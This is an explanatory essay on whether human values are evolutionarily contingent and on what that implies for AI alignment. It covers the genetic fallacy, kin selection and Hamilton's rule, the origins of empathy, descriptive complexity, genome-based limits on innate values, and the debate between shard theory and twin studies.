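# The Evolutionary Contingency of Human Values and the Genetic Fallacy Objection

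## What does it mean to say that human values are contingent?

In philosophy, something is contingent if it could have been otherwise. To say that human values are contingent is to claim that what people care about depends on details of evolutionary and cultural history that might have gone differently. Charles Darwin published a version of this claim in *The Descent of Man* in 1871, and moral philosophers have argued about it ever since. Over the last twenty years, it has also become a standard premise in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

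Biologists explain the taste for sugar and the love of one's children in much the same way. Ancestors who liked sweet fruit ate more of it, got more calories, and more often lived to reproduce. Infants with devoted parents survived more often than neglected ones, and they inherited their parents' dispositions. Yet hardly anybody thinks the two attitudes are equally important, which suggests that the origin of a value does not settle what it is worth.

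Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in inherited ways that affect how many of their offspring survive. Over many generations, the variants that leave more descendants become common. Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes. Inclusive fitness also counts the organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. A trait is an adaptation if it spread because it raised fitness, and a by-product if it only accompanied a trait that selection favoured. It can be hard to tell which a trait is. Most researchers think the human capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, but some think it is a by-product of general intelligence.

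None of this requires anyone to want fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the site Read the Sequences, that no human being had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. People ate fruit and raised children long before then because they wanted the fruit and loved the children. Philosophers call something a terminal value when a person wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental value when the person wants it only as a means to something else. For most parents, a child's health is a terminal value, while the bus fare to the doctor has instrumental value. Sweet food and healthy children were both means to reproductive success, but people value them as ends, so they still enjoy sweets that have no calories and love children they have adopted.

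### Three claims in one

People who call human values contingent usually mean several things together: that selection explains why humans value what they do, that a different history would have given different values, and that no simple principle unifies the result. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares state the historical side of this in If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Humanity's higher ideals, they write, are "contingent on the particulars of our ancient primate history"; friendship, for instance, is a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe. The argument against a unifying principle appears in the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*. Selection installs psychological drives, the drives keep running whatever their original use, and so there is no reason to expect that people's terminal values reduce to any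 one thing. (This is weaker than it may look. Having no reason to expect a unifying principle is some way short of showing that there is none.)

A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others, but they are easy to mistake for a single claim because they are so often made together.

Someone can accept the evolutionary explanation of human values and still doubt that a different history would have changed them much. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, starts from the idea that evolution gave humans a moral sense because it solved certain problems, such as cooperation in small groups of clever primates whose children need a great deal of care. It then suggests that convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution, could bring AI systems to values like ours. On this kind of view, selection explains why parents love their children,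 and they would probably love them if evolution ran again.

Darwin accepted that human values have an evolutionary explanation and depend on history, but he still proposed a single standard of morality. He inferred that parental affection arose largely through natural selection. He denied that another social animal, if it became as intelligent as we are, would acquire "exactly the same moral sense as ours", and gave the example of people reared like hive-bees. His standard was the general good, which he defined as the rearing of the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health. He meant it for judging conduct and distinguished it from the motives people act on, so one could accept it and still think that human motives are a disordered mix.

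Hedonism provides a clearer example. Suppose that people ultimately want only pleasure, and that selection attached pleasure to sweetness and to the company of one's children. A different evolutionary history would have attached it to other things, such as the smell of mud, and people would have pursued entirely different things. The same simple principle, that people ultimately want only pleasure, would still account for everything they pursued.

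One can also reject the simple principle without considering evolutionary history. In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that there are several basic duties, whereas Kant had derived all duties from one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* uses this contrast to introduce the dispute over pluralism. Ross's position doesn't depend on facts about primate evolution. A pluralist can think that care for one's children and fairness to strangers are demands that don't reduce to each other, and that both would bind any rational being, whatever its ancestry.

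Human values could be contingent even if natural selection explained almost nothing about them. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the near-abolition of slavery owed much to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, and they doubt that just any cultural history would have led there. They treat this cultural contingency as additional to the biological accidents. But someone could accept their account of slavery and consider human values thoroughly contingent while believing that natural selection supplied only a clever, teachable brain and that upbringing did the rest.

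The claim that selection explains our values is also vaguer than the other two, because it can be about the capacity to value things or the content of our values. Selection may have given people the ability to make moral judgements without settling which judgements they make, much as it gave them the brains to do physics without settling the contents of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open both this possibility and the opposite one, that evolved emotions have shaped the content of moral judgements since humans began making them. In the case of sugar, selection seems to have fixed the content, since it favoured liking sweet things in particular. The same is probably true of love for one's own children. It is much harder to give a purely evolutionary explanation of the conviction that a stranger's child on another continent matters equally.

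### Explaining a value and justifying it

Explaining a value means saying how people came to have it, while justifying it means saying why it is worth having or why acting on it is right. A biologist would explain why parents love their children by describing how parental care helped our ancestors' infants survive. A father who is up at three in the morning would say that the baby is hungry. The biologist gives a cause of the father's concern, and the father gives a reason for what he does. Both answers can be true because they answer different questions. An article in the science magazine Nautilus describes the difference as one of standpoint: seen from the inside, people hold their moral beliefs for reasons, and those beliefs do not look like mere effects of causes.

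The difference is easy to miss because "morality" can mean both a set of facts about human beings (they judge, they blame, they feel guilty) and the norms they ought to follow. Biologists who study how morality evolved mean the facts. A philosopher who asks whether morality requires large sacrifices for distant strangers means the norms. Logicians call it the genetic fallacy when someone confuses the two and condemns or approves a value merely because of where it came from. The cake example shows how easily this can happen. Most people agree that a craving is a poor reason for a fourth slice, and one can easily credit evolutionary biology with that insight, although people thought so long before Darwin because they worried about their teeth.

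Still, the two questions are related. If there are moral truths and people can know them, that knowledge helps explain what people believe. But if selection explains the beliefs completely, without appeal to moral truths, one may wonder what supports them. How worrying that is depends on what moral truth would be.

Moral realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines them, hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. In debates about evolution, realists are nearly always taken to hold also that these truths are independent of anyone's attitudes. For a realist of this sort, parents ought to care for their children even in a world where evolution had left every parent indifferent. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Some think that no moral claim is true, and others think that moral truths exist but depend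 on what somebody cares about. A value could owe its existence to minds without changing whenever someone's opinion does. Cars, for example, depend on minds because people designed them, yet a car stays in the garage when nobody is thinking about it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* observes.

### From Darwin to the alignment debate

Darwin's immediate opponents were writers who traced conscience to God, and many readers took his account as an attack on conscience itself. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned the theory for undermining the foundations of social order. Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer, argued in 1872 that if Darwin was right, the moral sense was a "provincial prejudice" of one small planet. Darwin answered in his second edition that he hoped few people held their belief in virtue "on so weak a tenure".

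The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that evolution had "little or no bearing upon ethics". Every moral principle that anyone has ever held has an origin, he wrote in 1876, so having one cannot distinguish true principles from false ones. He proposed to base ethics on a few self-evident axioms about prudence, benevolence and justice. In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, the philosopher Lillehammer replies that Darwin's account is troubling less because moral beliefs have a history than because that history could easily have produced very different and abominable ones. He calls this the contingency challenge. It seems a fair correction, because Sidgwick answers the objection that our values evolved but not the objection that they might have evolved differently.

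The argument revived a century later, when in 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson, the leading figure in sociobiology (the evolutionary study of social behaviour), suggested taking ethics "temporarily from the hands of the philosophers". Peter Singer answered in 1981, much in Sidgwick's spirit, that reason can follow objective standards regardless of the effect on our genes. Michael Ruse in the 1980s and Richard Joyce in 2006 accepted Darwin's biology and took positions closer to Cobbe's.

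In essays from 2007 to 2009, Yudkowsky used the same history to ask what a designer would have to build into a machine for it to care about what humans care about. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he described how selection for a single thing, inclusive fitness, left humans with "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, fat, sons and daughters. *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, warns against leaving any of these desires out. A mind with nearly all human values but no boredom, he wrote, might replay one optimal experience forever. Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general readership in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concludes that building superhuman AI would kill everyone.

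### What people conclude from it

Writers have drawn three conclusions from this history, and they are conclusions about quite different things.

One conclusion drawn from this contingency is that human values take a long description. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of this view. *Complexity of value*, on Arbital, gives the fullest statement of it, arguing that even the shortest complete specification of what humans value, written in a fixed language such as computer code, would be very long because it would include so many independent facts. A second conclusion is that human values are unjustified or arbitrary. Cobbe thought this followed from Darwin's account and rejected the account for that reason, whereas Ruse and Joyce accept Darwin and draw the conclusion about morality. A third is that other minds need not share our values, which Yudkowsky and Soares conclude about aliens and,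 with more urgency, about AI.

None of these conclusions follows from contingency alone. "Seek sweet things" is a contingent preference with a short description, so the conclusion about length needs evidence that no compact rule underlies our values. The conclusion about justification needs a principle that connects a value's origin to its standing. Predicting what other minds will value requires knowing something about how those minds come about, and the prediction would not settle whether our own values are justified. For example, a species that lived on meat might find sugar tasteless, but that would not make it a mistake for humans to enjoy cake.

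Authors combine the conclusions in different ways. Yudkowsky accepts that values are complex and that other minds may lack them, but he refuses to call them unjustified. At the end of *Thou Art Godshatter* he grants that the tastes by which we judge evolution came from evolution, and adds, "So what?" Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that evolution left organisms with many partial stand-ins for fitness without combining them into one score, and he thinks nobody could write human values out in full. But he holds that large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, absorb human values from human text. He therefore denies that these models fall under the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

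According to Arbital, what is right could be simple to write down even if many possible AIs would not care about it, and in that case building an AI that did care might be fairly easy. The chapter *Better than Our Nature?* takes seriously Ruse's description of morality as an illusion foisted on us by our genes. It gives up moral realism on evolutionary grounds but holds that moral norms can still be justified, and it looks for that justification in their biological roots.

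Whether human values are justified matters in practice to anyone who hopes to give them to a machine. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires dealing carefully with arguments that natural selection discredits some of our values. If parents' preference for their own children over other people's were one of the discredited values, an engineer who copied human values faithfully would copy that error too.

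## How did natural selection give humans many values instead of one?

Natural selection favors a gene only if it raises the inclusive fitness of its carriers. Yet humans do not simply want descendants and work out everything else from that goal, as one might expect from such a process. An animal that did would eat because food kept it fertile, and it would lose interest in cake as soon as cake began to shorten its life.

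### Cues in place of a goal

The taste for sugar could spread without any animal knowing what it was good for. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who wrote that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" and adjust its behaviour to fit. Selection can only preserve mechanisms that worked well on average in the past.

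An animal's motivations have to respond to things it can detect. An animal looking at an apple can't detect its future grandchildren, but it can taste sweetness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how the two are connected. Sugar eaten in autumn turns into fat, which gets the animal through the winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. If its brain rewards the taste of apples, the animal doesn't have to foresee any of this. But sweetness doesn't help an animal choose a mate or decide which infant to feed, so those problems needed their own cues and rewards.

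Humans can foresee such chains, so why didn't selection replace the old rewards with a single desire for descendants once our ancestors could plan? Yudkowsky thinks a creature with only that desire is possible in principle. He rejects an objection people sometimes raise, that it would starve without a separate drive to eat. He argues that it would eat because it wants descendants and knows that starving creatures have none.

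Yudkowsky argues that selection didn't have time to make reproduction our only goal. Brains had run on rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences, and evolution can't redesign a whole system at once. Using the new ability to plan for the existing rewards was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness. Our ancestors also lacked the theory needed to pursue fitness directly, since biologists worked out the main causes of reproductive success only in the last century. Yudkowsky supposes that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that care about nothing but reproduction.

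Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". An organism does what its inherited mechanisms make it do, whether or not this still helps it reproduce. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the environment stays the same, so the evidence comes from cases where it has changed. If taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Yudkowsky's example, in Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, is a scoop of ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find. People still like the taste when artificial sweeteners remove the calories.

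Contraception is better evidence than sweeteners. One could say that a sweetener fools the tongue, but nobody who takes the pill is fooled. She knows that the sex will not lead to a child, prefers it that way, and wants the sex anyway. (A defender of fitness-maximising might reply that two well-fed children can produce more grandchildren than eight hungry ones. That could explain why couples space their births, though hardly why some people choose to have no children at all.)

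### Relatives

Sugar and sex are fairly selfish pleasures. It is less obvious how selection could have made people care about others, since a gene that makes its carrier give things away should lose out to one that doesn't. Parental care was never much of a puzzle, because fitness is measured by offspring. Sacrifices for siblings and cousins were harder to explain.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the solution in a three-page letter, *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963). What matters, he argued, is whether the behaviour benefits the gene, and relatives are likely to carry copies of it. Let *c* be the cost to the animal that helps and *b* the benefit to the one that receives the help, both measured in offspring. Let *r* be their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. A gene for helping spreads if

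*rb* > *c*.

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. If warning a brother of a hawk leaves an animal with one fewer offspring on average, the brother must gain more than two for the habit to spread. A half-brother, with a relatedness of one quarter, must gain more than four, and a cousin, with one eighth, more than eight.

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), Hamilton worked out the mathematics and introduced the term inclusive fitness. He treated parental care as one of several ways of helping relatives, since a full sibling is as closely related as a child. He wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting" to maximise inclusive fitness. The mathematics describes which genes spread, and animals don't need to calculate it.

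Biologists have tried to measure these quantities in the wild. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) used records of a small woodland bird in a Sheffield valley. Most nests fail, usually because of predators, and some birds that lose their own brood late in the season help to feed another pair's chicks. One helper adds about 0.29 surviving sons to the brood. Multiplying this by the helper's average relatedness to the chicks, 0.16, gives a benefit of 0.047. Sparing the father some work raises the total to 0.0479, which is more than the helper's loss of 0.0287.

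The estimate of the cost of helping is the weak point. Helpers survived better than birds that had a relative to help but didn't. Hatchwell and colleagues attributed this to the helpers being healthier to begin with, and inferred a cost of 23 percentage points in yearly survival from a third group, birds with no relative to help. Given their other figures, the rule would still hold unless the cost reached about 38 points.

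*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* raises a more general doubt about such studies. They usually start from a behaviour that already exists, and has therefore presumably been favoured by selection, and then check that it satisfies the rule. A better study would include animals that could have helped but didn't. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) had a few such cases in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*. In 19 years and 2,230 litters they saw five adoptions of orphans, all by relatives and all satisfying the rule. Two other orphaned litters had a nursing relative nearby who did not adopt. Each of those females already had three young, and the researchers estimated that adopting a fourth would have reduced her inclusive fitness. Hamilton's rule predicts this, but there were very few cases, and in two of the five adoptions the estimated gain was only 0.0002.

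Animals rely on cues to identify their relatives. Long-tailed tits recognise relatives by calls they learned when young, and many helpers end up feeding unrelated chicks. Squirrel mothers seem to treat any young in their nest as their own. When experimenters swapped young between nests, the foster young grew as fast as the others. People use cues too. According to *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, living in the same home has more effect on how siblings treat each other than genetic relatedness does, and seeing one's mother care for a newborn also makes a person more altruistic towards that child later.

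This is why adoptive parents come to love their children. A couple who bring home a baby and feed her through the night get most of the cues that parents have always had. Hamilton's rule helps explain why parental love exists, but as Yudkowsky writes in *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (Read the Sequences), mothers love their children for the children's own sake and not for their genes.

### Friends

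Friends are usually unrelated, so kin selection can't explain why people make sacrifices for them. One explanation is reciprocity, which the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971. Suppose that sharing meat lowers a hunter's fitness by one unit and raises a hungry neighbour's by three. If the two never meet again, the hunter does better to keep the meat. If the chance that the neighbour will return the favour on the same terms is more than one in three, sharing raises the hunter's fitness on average. A disposition to like generous people and resent cheats would lead people to share in this way without keeping a tally of favours.

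Reciprocity explains fair-weather friends better than true ones. A person who is badly ill needs help most and is least likely to return it, and some people have died for their friends. Yudkowsky explains true friendship by partner choice. People try to tell who is devoted to them and who is only trading favours, and they give their own devotion to those who seem devoted. Someone with many true friends is much safer than someone with many trading partners, so natural selection can favour being the kind of person others would choose, even if that devotion is occasionally fatal. It probably helps that real devotion is easier to keep up than fake devotion.

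Some evidence suggests that human generosity goes beyond simple exchange. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* describes experiments in different human societies in which people shared more than economists' models of self-interest predicted. Researchers have proposed that punishment by peers and the wish for a good reputation explain the difference. The reputation explanation fits partner choice well, but punishment would produce generosity even among people who couldn't choose their partners.

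These explanations become weaker the further the behaviour extends beyond family and friends. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, one speaker explains Gandhi, who tried to serve all humanity, by saying only that he believed certain things about what should be done, and did them. The other complains that this "could explain any possible human behavior". The first speaker then adds a capacity for moral argument, intuitions such as fairness and empathy, and a taste for simple principles. The complaint still seems right, because although these ingredients are plausible, nobody could have predicted Gandhi from them.

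### Empathy as a by-product

Some traits are by-products of others and have no advantage of their own. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, and the colour itself did not help our ancestors survive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that empathy also started as a by-product.

On one account, our ancestors lived among rivals and needed to predict who would stand by them and who would betray them. Other people's brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use their own, very similar brain as a model. They could imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires and see what they would then think. But this imagining also affected their own feelings, so someone who saw a companion drop a rock on his toe imagined the pain, felt a little of it, and winced. Selection favoured the ability to predict others, and this shared feeling came with it. Later,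 on this account, feelings for friends, lovers and family blurred together into a general kindness.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this "one guess" and allow that the roots of empathy may go back long before primates. Their caution is warranted because brain scans support only part of the guess. Watching someone in pain activates some of the same regions as being in pain, which supports the idea that people use their own brains to model others. But it doesn't show that the shared feeling was useless when it first appeared.

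The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that empathy was useful from the start. He traced it to parental care, since mothers who were upset by their infants' distress looked after them better and raised more of them. The response later extended to others. Mice react more strongly to pain when a cage-mate is also in pain, which fits an origin in parental care better than one in tribal politics. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people largely learn to share feelings. For instance, when adults imitate a baby's expressions, the baby learns to connect the sight of an expression with its own feeling.

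These accounts are hard to choose between because they all predict that adults will wince. But people can reduce their empathy, as they often do with enemies, so selection could presumably have weakened it further if it had been only harmful. This counts against the view that empathy is purely a by-product. Even if it began as an accident, it may have lasted because it was useful.

### One origin, many values

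Heylighen finds more unity in this history than Yudkowsky does. He traces all values to autopoiesis, the process by which living things keep producing and repairing themselves to stay alive. Some things help this process and others threaten it, and he takes that difference to be the origin of good and bad. Even a cell membrane lets in food and keeps out poisons, and a bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer.

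More complex animals have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Selectors that evolved later let animals anticipate harm sooner. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, while an animal that can imagine the pain walks around it. In Heylighen's view, these mechanisms support and correct one another, and all of them steer a single drive to survive, grow and reproduce.

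Heylighen and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Heylighen emphasises that selection removes organisms whose mechanisms systematically mislead them, while Yudkowsky emphasises that the mechanisms can produce behaviour that doesn't increase fitness. Both can be right because removal takes many generations, and selection has had little time to respond to recent inventions such as cheap chocolate and the pill.

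Self-maintenance is a less convincing source for altruism. A long-tailed tit that feeds another pair's chicks lowers its own chance of surviving the year without producing any young. Heylighen counts reproduction as part of self-maintenance, but the helper isn't reproducing. Heylighen would also have to count the survival of its genes in other birds, which would turn his single source of value back into inclusive fitness.

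Natural selection, though a single origin, gave humans many values because nothing a primate can perceive is a reliable guide to fitness in every situation. Food concentration may come close for a bacterium, but a primate has to eat, find a mate, raise infants and keep its allies. Heylighen agrees that selection produced many values, and compares conscious reflection to a discussion among mechanisms with different priorities.

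Even so, many cues need not mean many terminal values. In Yudkowsky's account the cues work by producing rewards, and a hedonist could say that reward is the only thing anyone ultimately wants. But if the parents of a missing child were offered a pill that would make them certain she was safe, most would refuse it and go on searching. This suggests that they want her to be safe, not merely to feel that she is. The hedonist can reply that they refuse because they can't bear the thought of giving up the search. Selection would have favoured parents who refused the pill for either reason, so we can't use evolutionary history to decide which explanation is right.

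## Do messy origins mean that values need a long description?

Natural selection left humans with many separate desires, and Yudkowsky infers from this that no short rule could cover everything people want. His conclusion is about length, so it helps to know how to measure the length of a description.

### Measuring a description

The usual measure is descriptive complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. It is the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed language, that produces the thing in full. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list of results. The first million digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them, so their descriptive complexity is low.

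The choice of language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because adding a translator of fixed length lets a program written for one language run in another. A more serious difficulty is that no general method finds the shortest program. Writing a short program for something shows that it is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex. A short program can generate the digits of pi, for example, but someone who had never thought about circles wouldn't find it.

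A program that captured human values would have to judge possible futures as people would. The American philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people value for their own sake, including life, health, happiness and truth. His list fits in a paragraph, but only because his readers already know what happiness is. A program that couldn't rely on this knowledge would have to spell it out, which nobody has managed to do.

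### Does a messy process give a messy product?

The case for a long description starts from accidents of history. If a detail of human values depends on such an accident and can't be worked out from anything else about us, the description has to state it separately, like the result of a coin toss. Many such details would make the description long.

But selection can also erase accidents. In many species about half of the young are male, and the British biologist R. A. Fisher explained why in 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren. Genes for having sons then spread until males are no longer scarce, and the same happens with daughters when females are scarce. Mammals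 and birds have different sex chromosomes, yet in both groups close to half of the young are male.

A messy history can have a simple result when one solution is best and selection can reach it from many starting points. Tuna, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors, but they all evolved much the same streamlined outline because it reduces drag in water. A few numbers describe that outline fairly well.

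People can also mistake a simple thing for a complex one. A computer draws the Mandelbrot set, a famous mathematical figure, by taking a number, squaring it, adding a constant, and repeating this many times to see whether the result stays small. The figure's edge shows new detail however far one zooms in, and someone who saw only the picture would be unlikely to guess that a few lines of code had produced it. Human behaviour might look more complicated than the values behind it for a similar reason.

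Fisher's case is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky than it first appears, because values differ from the sex ratio. The sex ratio is a result of selection, whereas values belong to the mechanisms that produce such results, and those mechanisms can be intricate even when the result is simple. "Half and half" completely describes the sex ratio of mammals, but describing how a mammalian embryo becomes male or female would take a textbook. Similarly, Hamilton's rule for helping relatives is as simple as Fisher's argument, but parents value their children, not what the rule describes.

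### How much could the genome hold?

We can put an upper limit on how much information the innate part of human values contains. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to specify because DNA has four bases. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Innate values can't contain more information than this, apart from whatever is needed to describe the fertilised egg and the chemistry that turns DNA into a body.

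The useful part of the genome is probably much smaller. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reports that less than 15 per cent of the human genome is under detectable selection, which would leave at most about 116 megabytes. One estimate it cites, 8.2 per cent, would leave about 64 megabytes. Even these regions probably hold less than two bits per base, because different sequences can often do the same job. But the rest of the genome could hold a good deal of information in total, spread over many sites where selection is too weak to detect.

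Most of this genetic information has nothing to do with values. Genes also have to make haemoglobin, kidneys and the enzymes that digest bread. More than 80 per cent of human genes are active somewhere in the brain, but brain cells, like other cells, need genes for burning sugar and repairing their membranes.

However, Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a lower limit on the length of a description of innate values, and the genome provides only an upper one. A megabyte of plain text is about as long as a very long novel, so the description could fill anything from a postcard to a shelf of such novels without exceeding the limit.

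In 2007 Yudkowsky tried to calculate a tighter limit in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Copying errors damage DNA in every generation, and selection has to remove the damage as fast as it appears. Mammals miscopy about one base in a hundred million per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that removing one harmful mutation takes one death, however harmful the mutation is. A mutation that always kills disappears with its first carrier, while one that kills one carrier in ten thousand spreads to about ten thousand carriers before it causes a death. Preserving a slightly useful base therefore takes as much selection as preserving a vital one. He estimated the strength of selection in mammals at roughly one bit per generation, which means that about half of the young die or fail to reproduce. From this he concluded that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful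 bases, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, and it gave a different answer. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, Yudkowsky's mistake was to assume that one death removes only one mutation. Animals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die young, and each death removes all of that animal's mutations.

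The effect is large. If animals carry *N* harmful mutations on average, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √*N*, so selection that removes the worse half can offset about √*N* new mutations per animal each generation. With *L* meaningful bases and an error rate of *u* per base, each animal gets about *uL* new mutations, while *N* grows in proportion to *L*. Selection can therefore keep up until *L* reaches roughly 1/*u*², whereas Yudkowsky had put the limit at about 1/*u*. With an error rate of one in a hundred million, the limit rises from a hundred million bases to ten million billion, far more than the genome contains.

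Watkins derives the same result mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies, and asks how long a message she can send if her friend outside catches a single fly and reads its DNA. If the flies reproduce sexually, the answer is on the order of 1/*u*² bits, provided that the genome is very long and the population is larger than about 1/(4*u*). For humans, that threshold would be 25 million people, but Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of only about ten thousand in their worked example for the human genome. They think the amount of information selection can maintain is still an open problem. Yudkowsky also advised people not to cite his calculation, so there is no good reason to believe in the limit of 25 megabytes.

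Similar doubts affect estimates of how much selection could have added since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about five million years ago. An older theory allowed roughly one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, that makes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, about as much as a short story. An example by Hledík and colleagues allows about 600 bits per generation, which would make 15 megabytes, although they doubt that selection ever worked so efficiently. The specifically human part of our innate values might therefore be very small, but these estimates don't show that it is.

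Using these figures to measure values at all is also a problem, because Hledík and colleagues count only the information that selection put into the genome. If chance settled which base occupies a certain position, that position counts for nothing. But if chance settled some detail of what people find funny, a complete description of human values would still have to include it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the related point to Yudkowsky that if a programmer corrects a few bits in an otherwise random program, the random bits may still affect what the program does.

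### What learning adds

The genome limits the complexity only of what people get from their genes. Yudkowsky noted in the same discussion that a brain becomes more complex once it is exposed to the world. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning lets organisms get past the limit on how fast selection can move information from the environment into the genome. For example, a girl might do anything for her village, even though her genes contain no information about it.

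Some writers think that nearly all values are learned. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. In their theory, values are "shards", which are influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. When someone sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough smiles, she develops a lasting tendency to seek out her friends. *Shard theory*, a post that asks whether the theory is true of humans, gives their example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to keep track of where it might be.

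Pope and Turner argue that genes couldn't install most values directly. Genes can build a blink reflex, because it needs only a simple circuit that can be the same in every baby. But each child has to learn the concept of death, and nobody could know in advance which of her brain cells will represent it. Genes therefore can't connect fear to that concept as they connect a blink to a puff of air. Pope and Turner conclude that evolution supplied some crude rewards and a general ability to learn, and that people acquire most of their values through learning.

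If this is right, the innate basis of human values may have a fairly short description, but the values themselves may not. A description of what an adult values would have to include the rewards, the way her brain learns, and everything in her experience that shaped those values. Shortening it to "whatever a human brain comes to want after a normal childhood" would still require a description of a normal childhood.

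*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives language a larger role, proposing that values are mostly concepts, such as justice, that people learn through language and that become connected to simpler rewards. The author expects to be wrong about many of the details. If the main idea is right, though, a description of our values would have to include much of what people have said to each other about them.

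Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory gives genes too small a role. His evidence comes from heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins have a correlation of 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins 0.35, the simplest method doubles the difference, which gives a heritability of 0.5.

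Miller cites a 2015 review of 2,748 papers, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. He puts the heritability of the main personality traits at about 40 per cent and connects these traits with values. People who score high on agreeableness, for instance, care more about friendship and compassion. He adds that heritability often rises with age, and that for intelligence it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience did everything else.

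The Psychologist reports that twin researchers routinely test whether identical twins have similar values because people treat them more alike. For prejudice, political orientation and religiosity, the evidence so far suggests that similar treatment isn't the explanation.

Miller's figures are good evidence that genes affect values, but they don't show how. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter explains that having two legs is innate but not very heritable, because nearly everyone has the same genes for it and most of the differences come from accidents. Miller and colleagues found that the way people use mobile phones is significantly heritable, although nobody's ancestors evolved to use phones. Presumably genes affect how sociable or restless people are, which affects what they do with a phone. Genes could affect learned values in the same way. A child who enjoys company slightly more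 than her brother will look for more of it, and by adulthood the difference between them may be much larger, which would explain why heritability can rise with age.

Shard theorists can therefore accept the twin studies. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain influenced Pope and Turner, replied to Miller's essay, *The heritability of human values*, that he finds such studies compelling and often brings them up himself. He suspected a misunderstanding. Turner agreed that evolution could favour people who grow up to fear death, and denied only that genes can build a circuit that responds to the thought of death and nothing else. Earlier in the discussion, Miller had told another commenter that thousands of genes interact to build even a finger, in ways too complicated for anyone to follow. He argued that our failure to imagine how genes could code for a fear of death therefore doesn't show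 that they can't. That seems a fair reply to anyone who says that genes could never produce such a fear, but it doesn't show that they produce it without learning.

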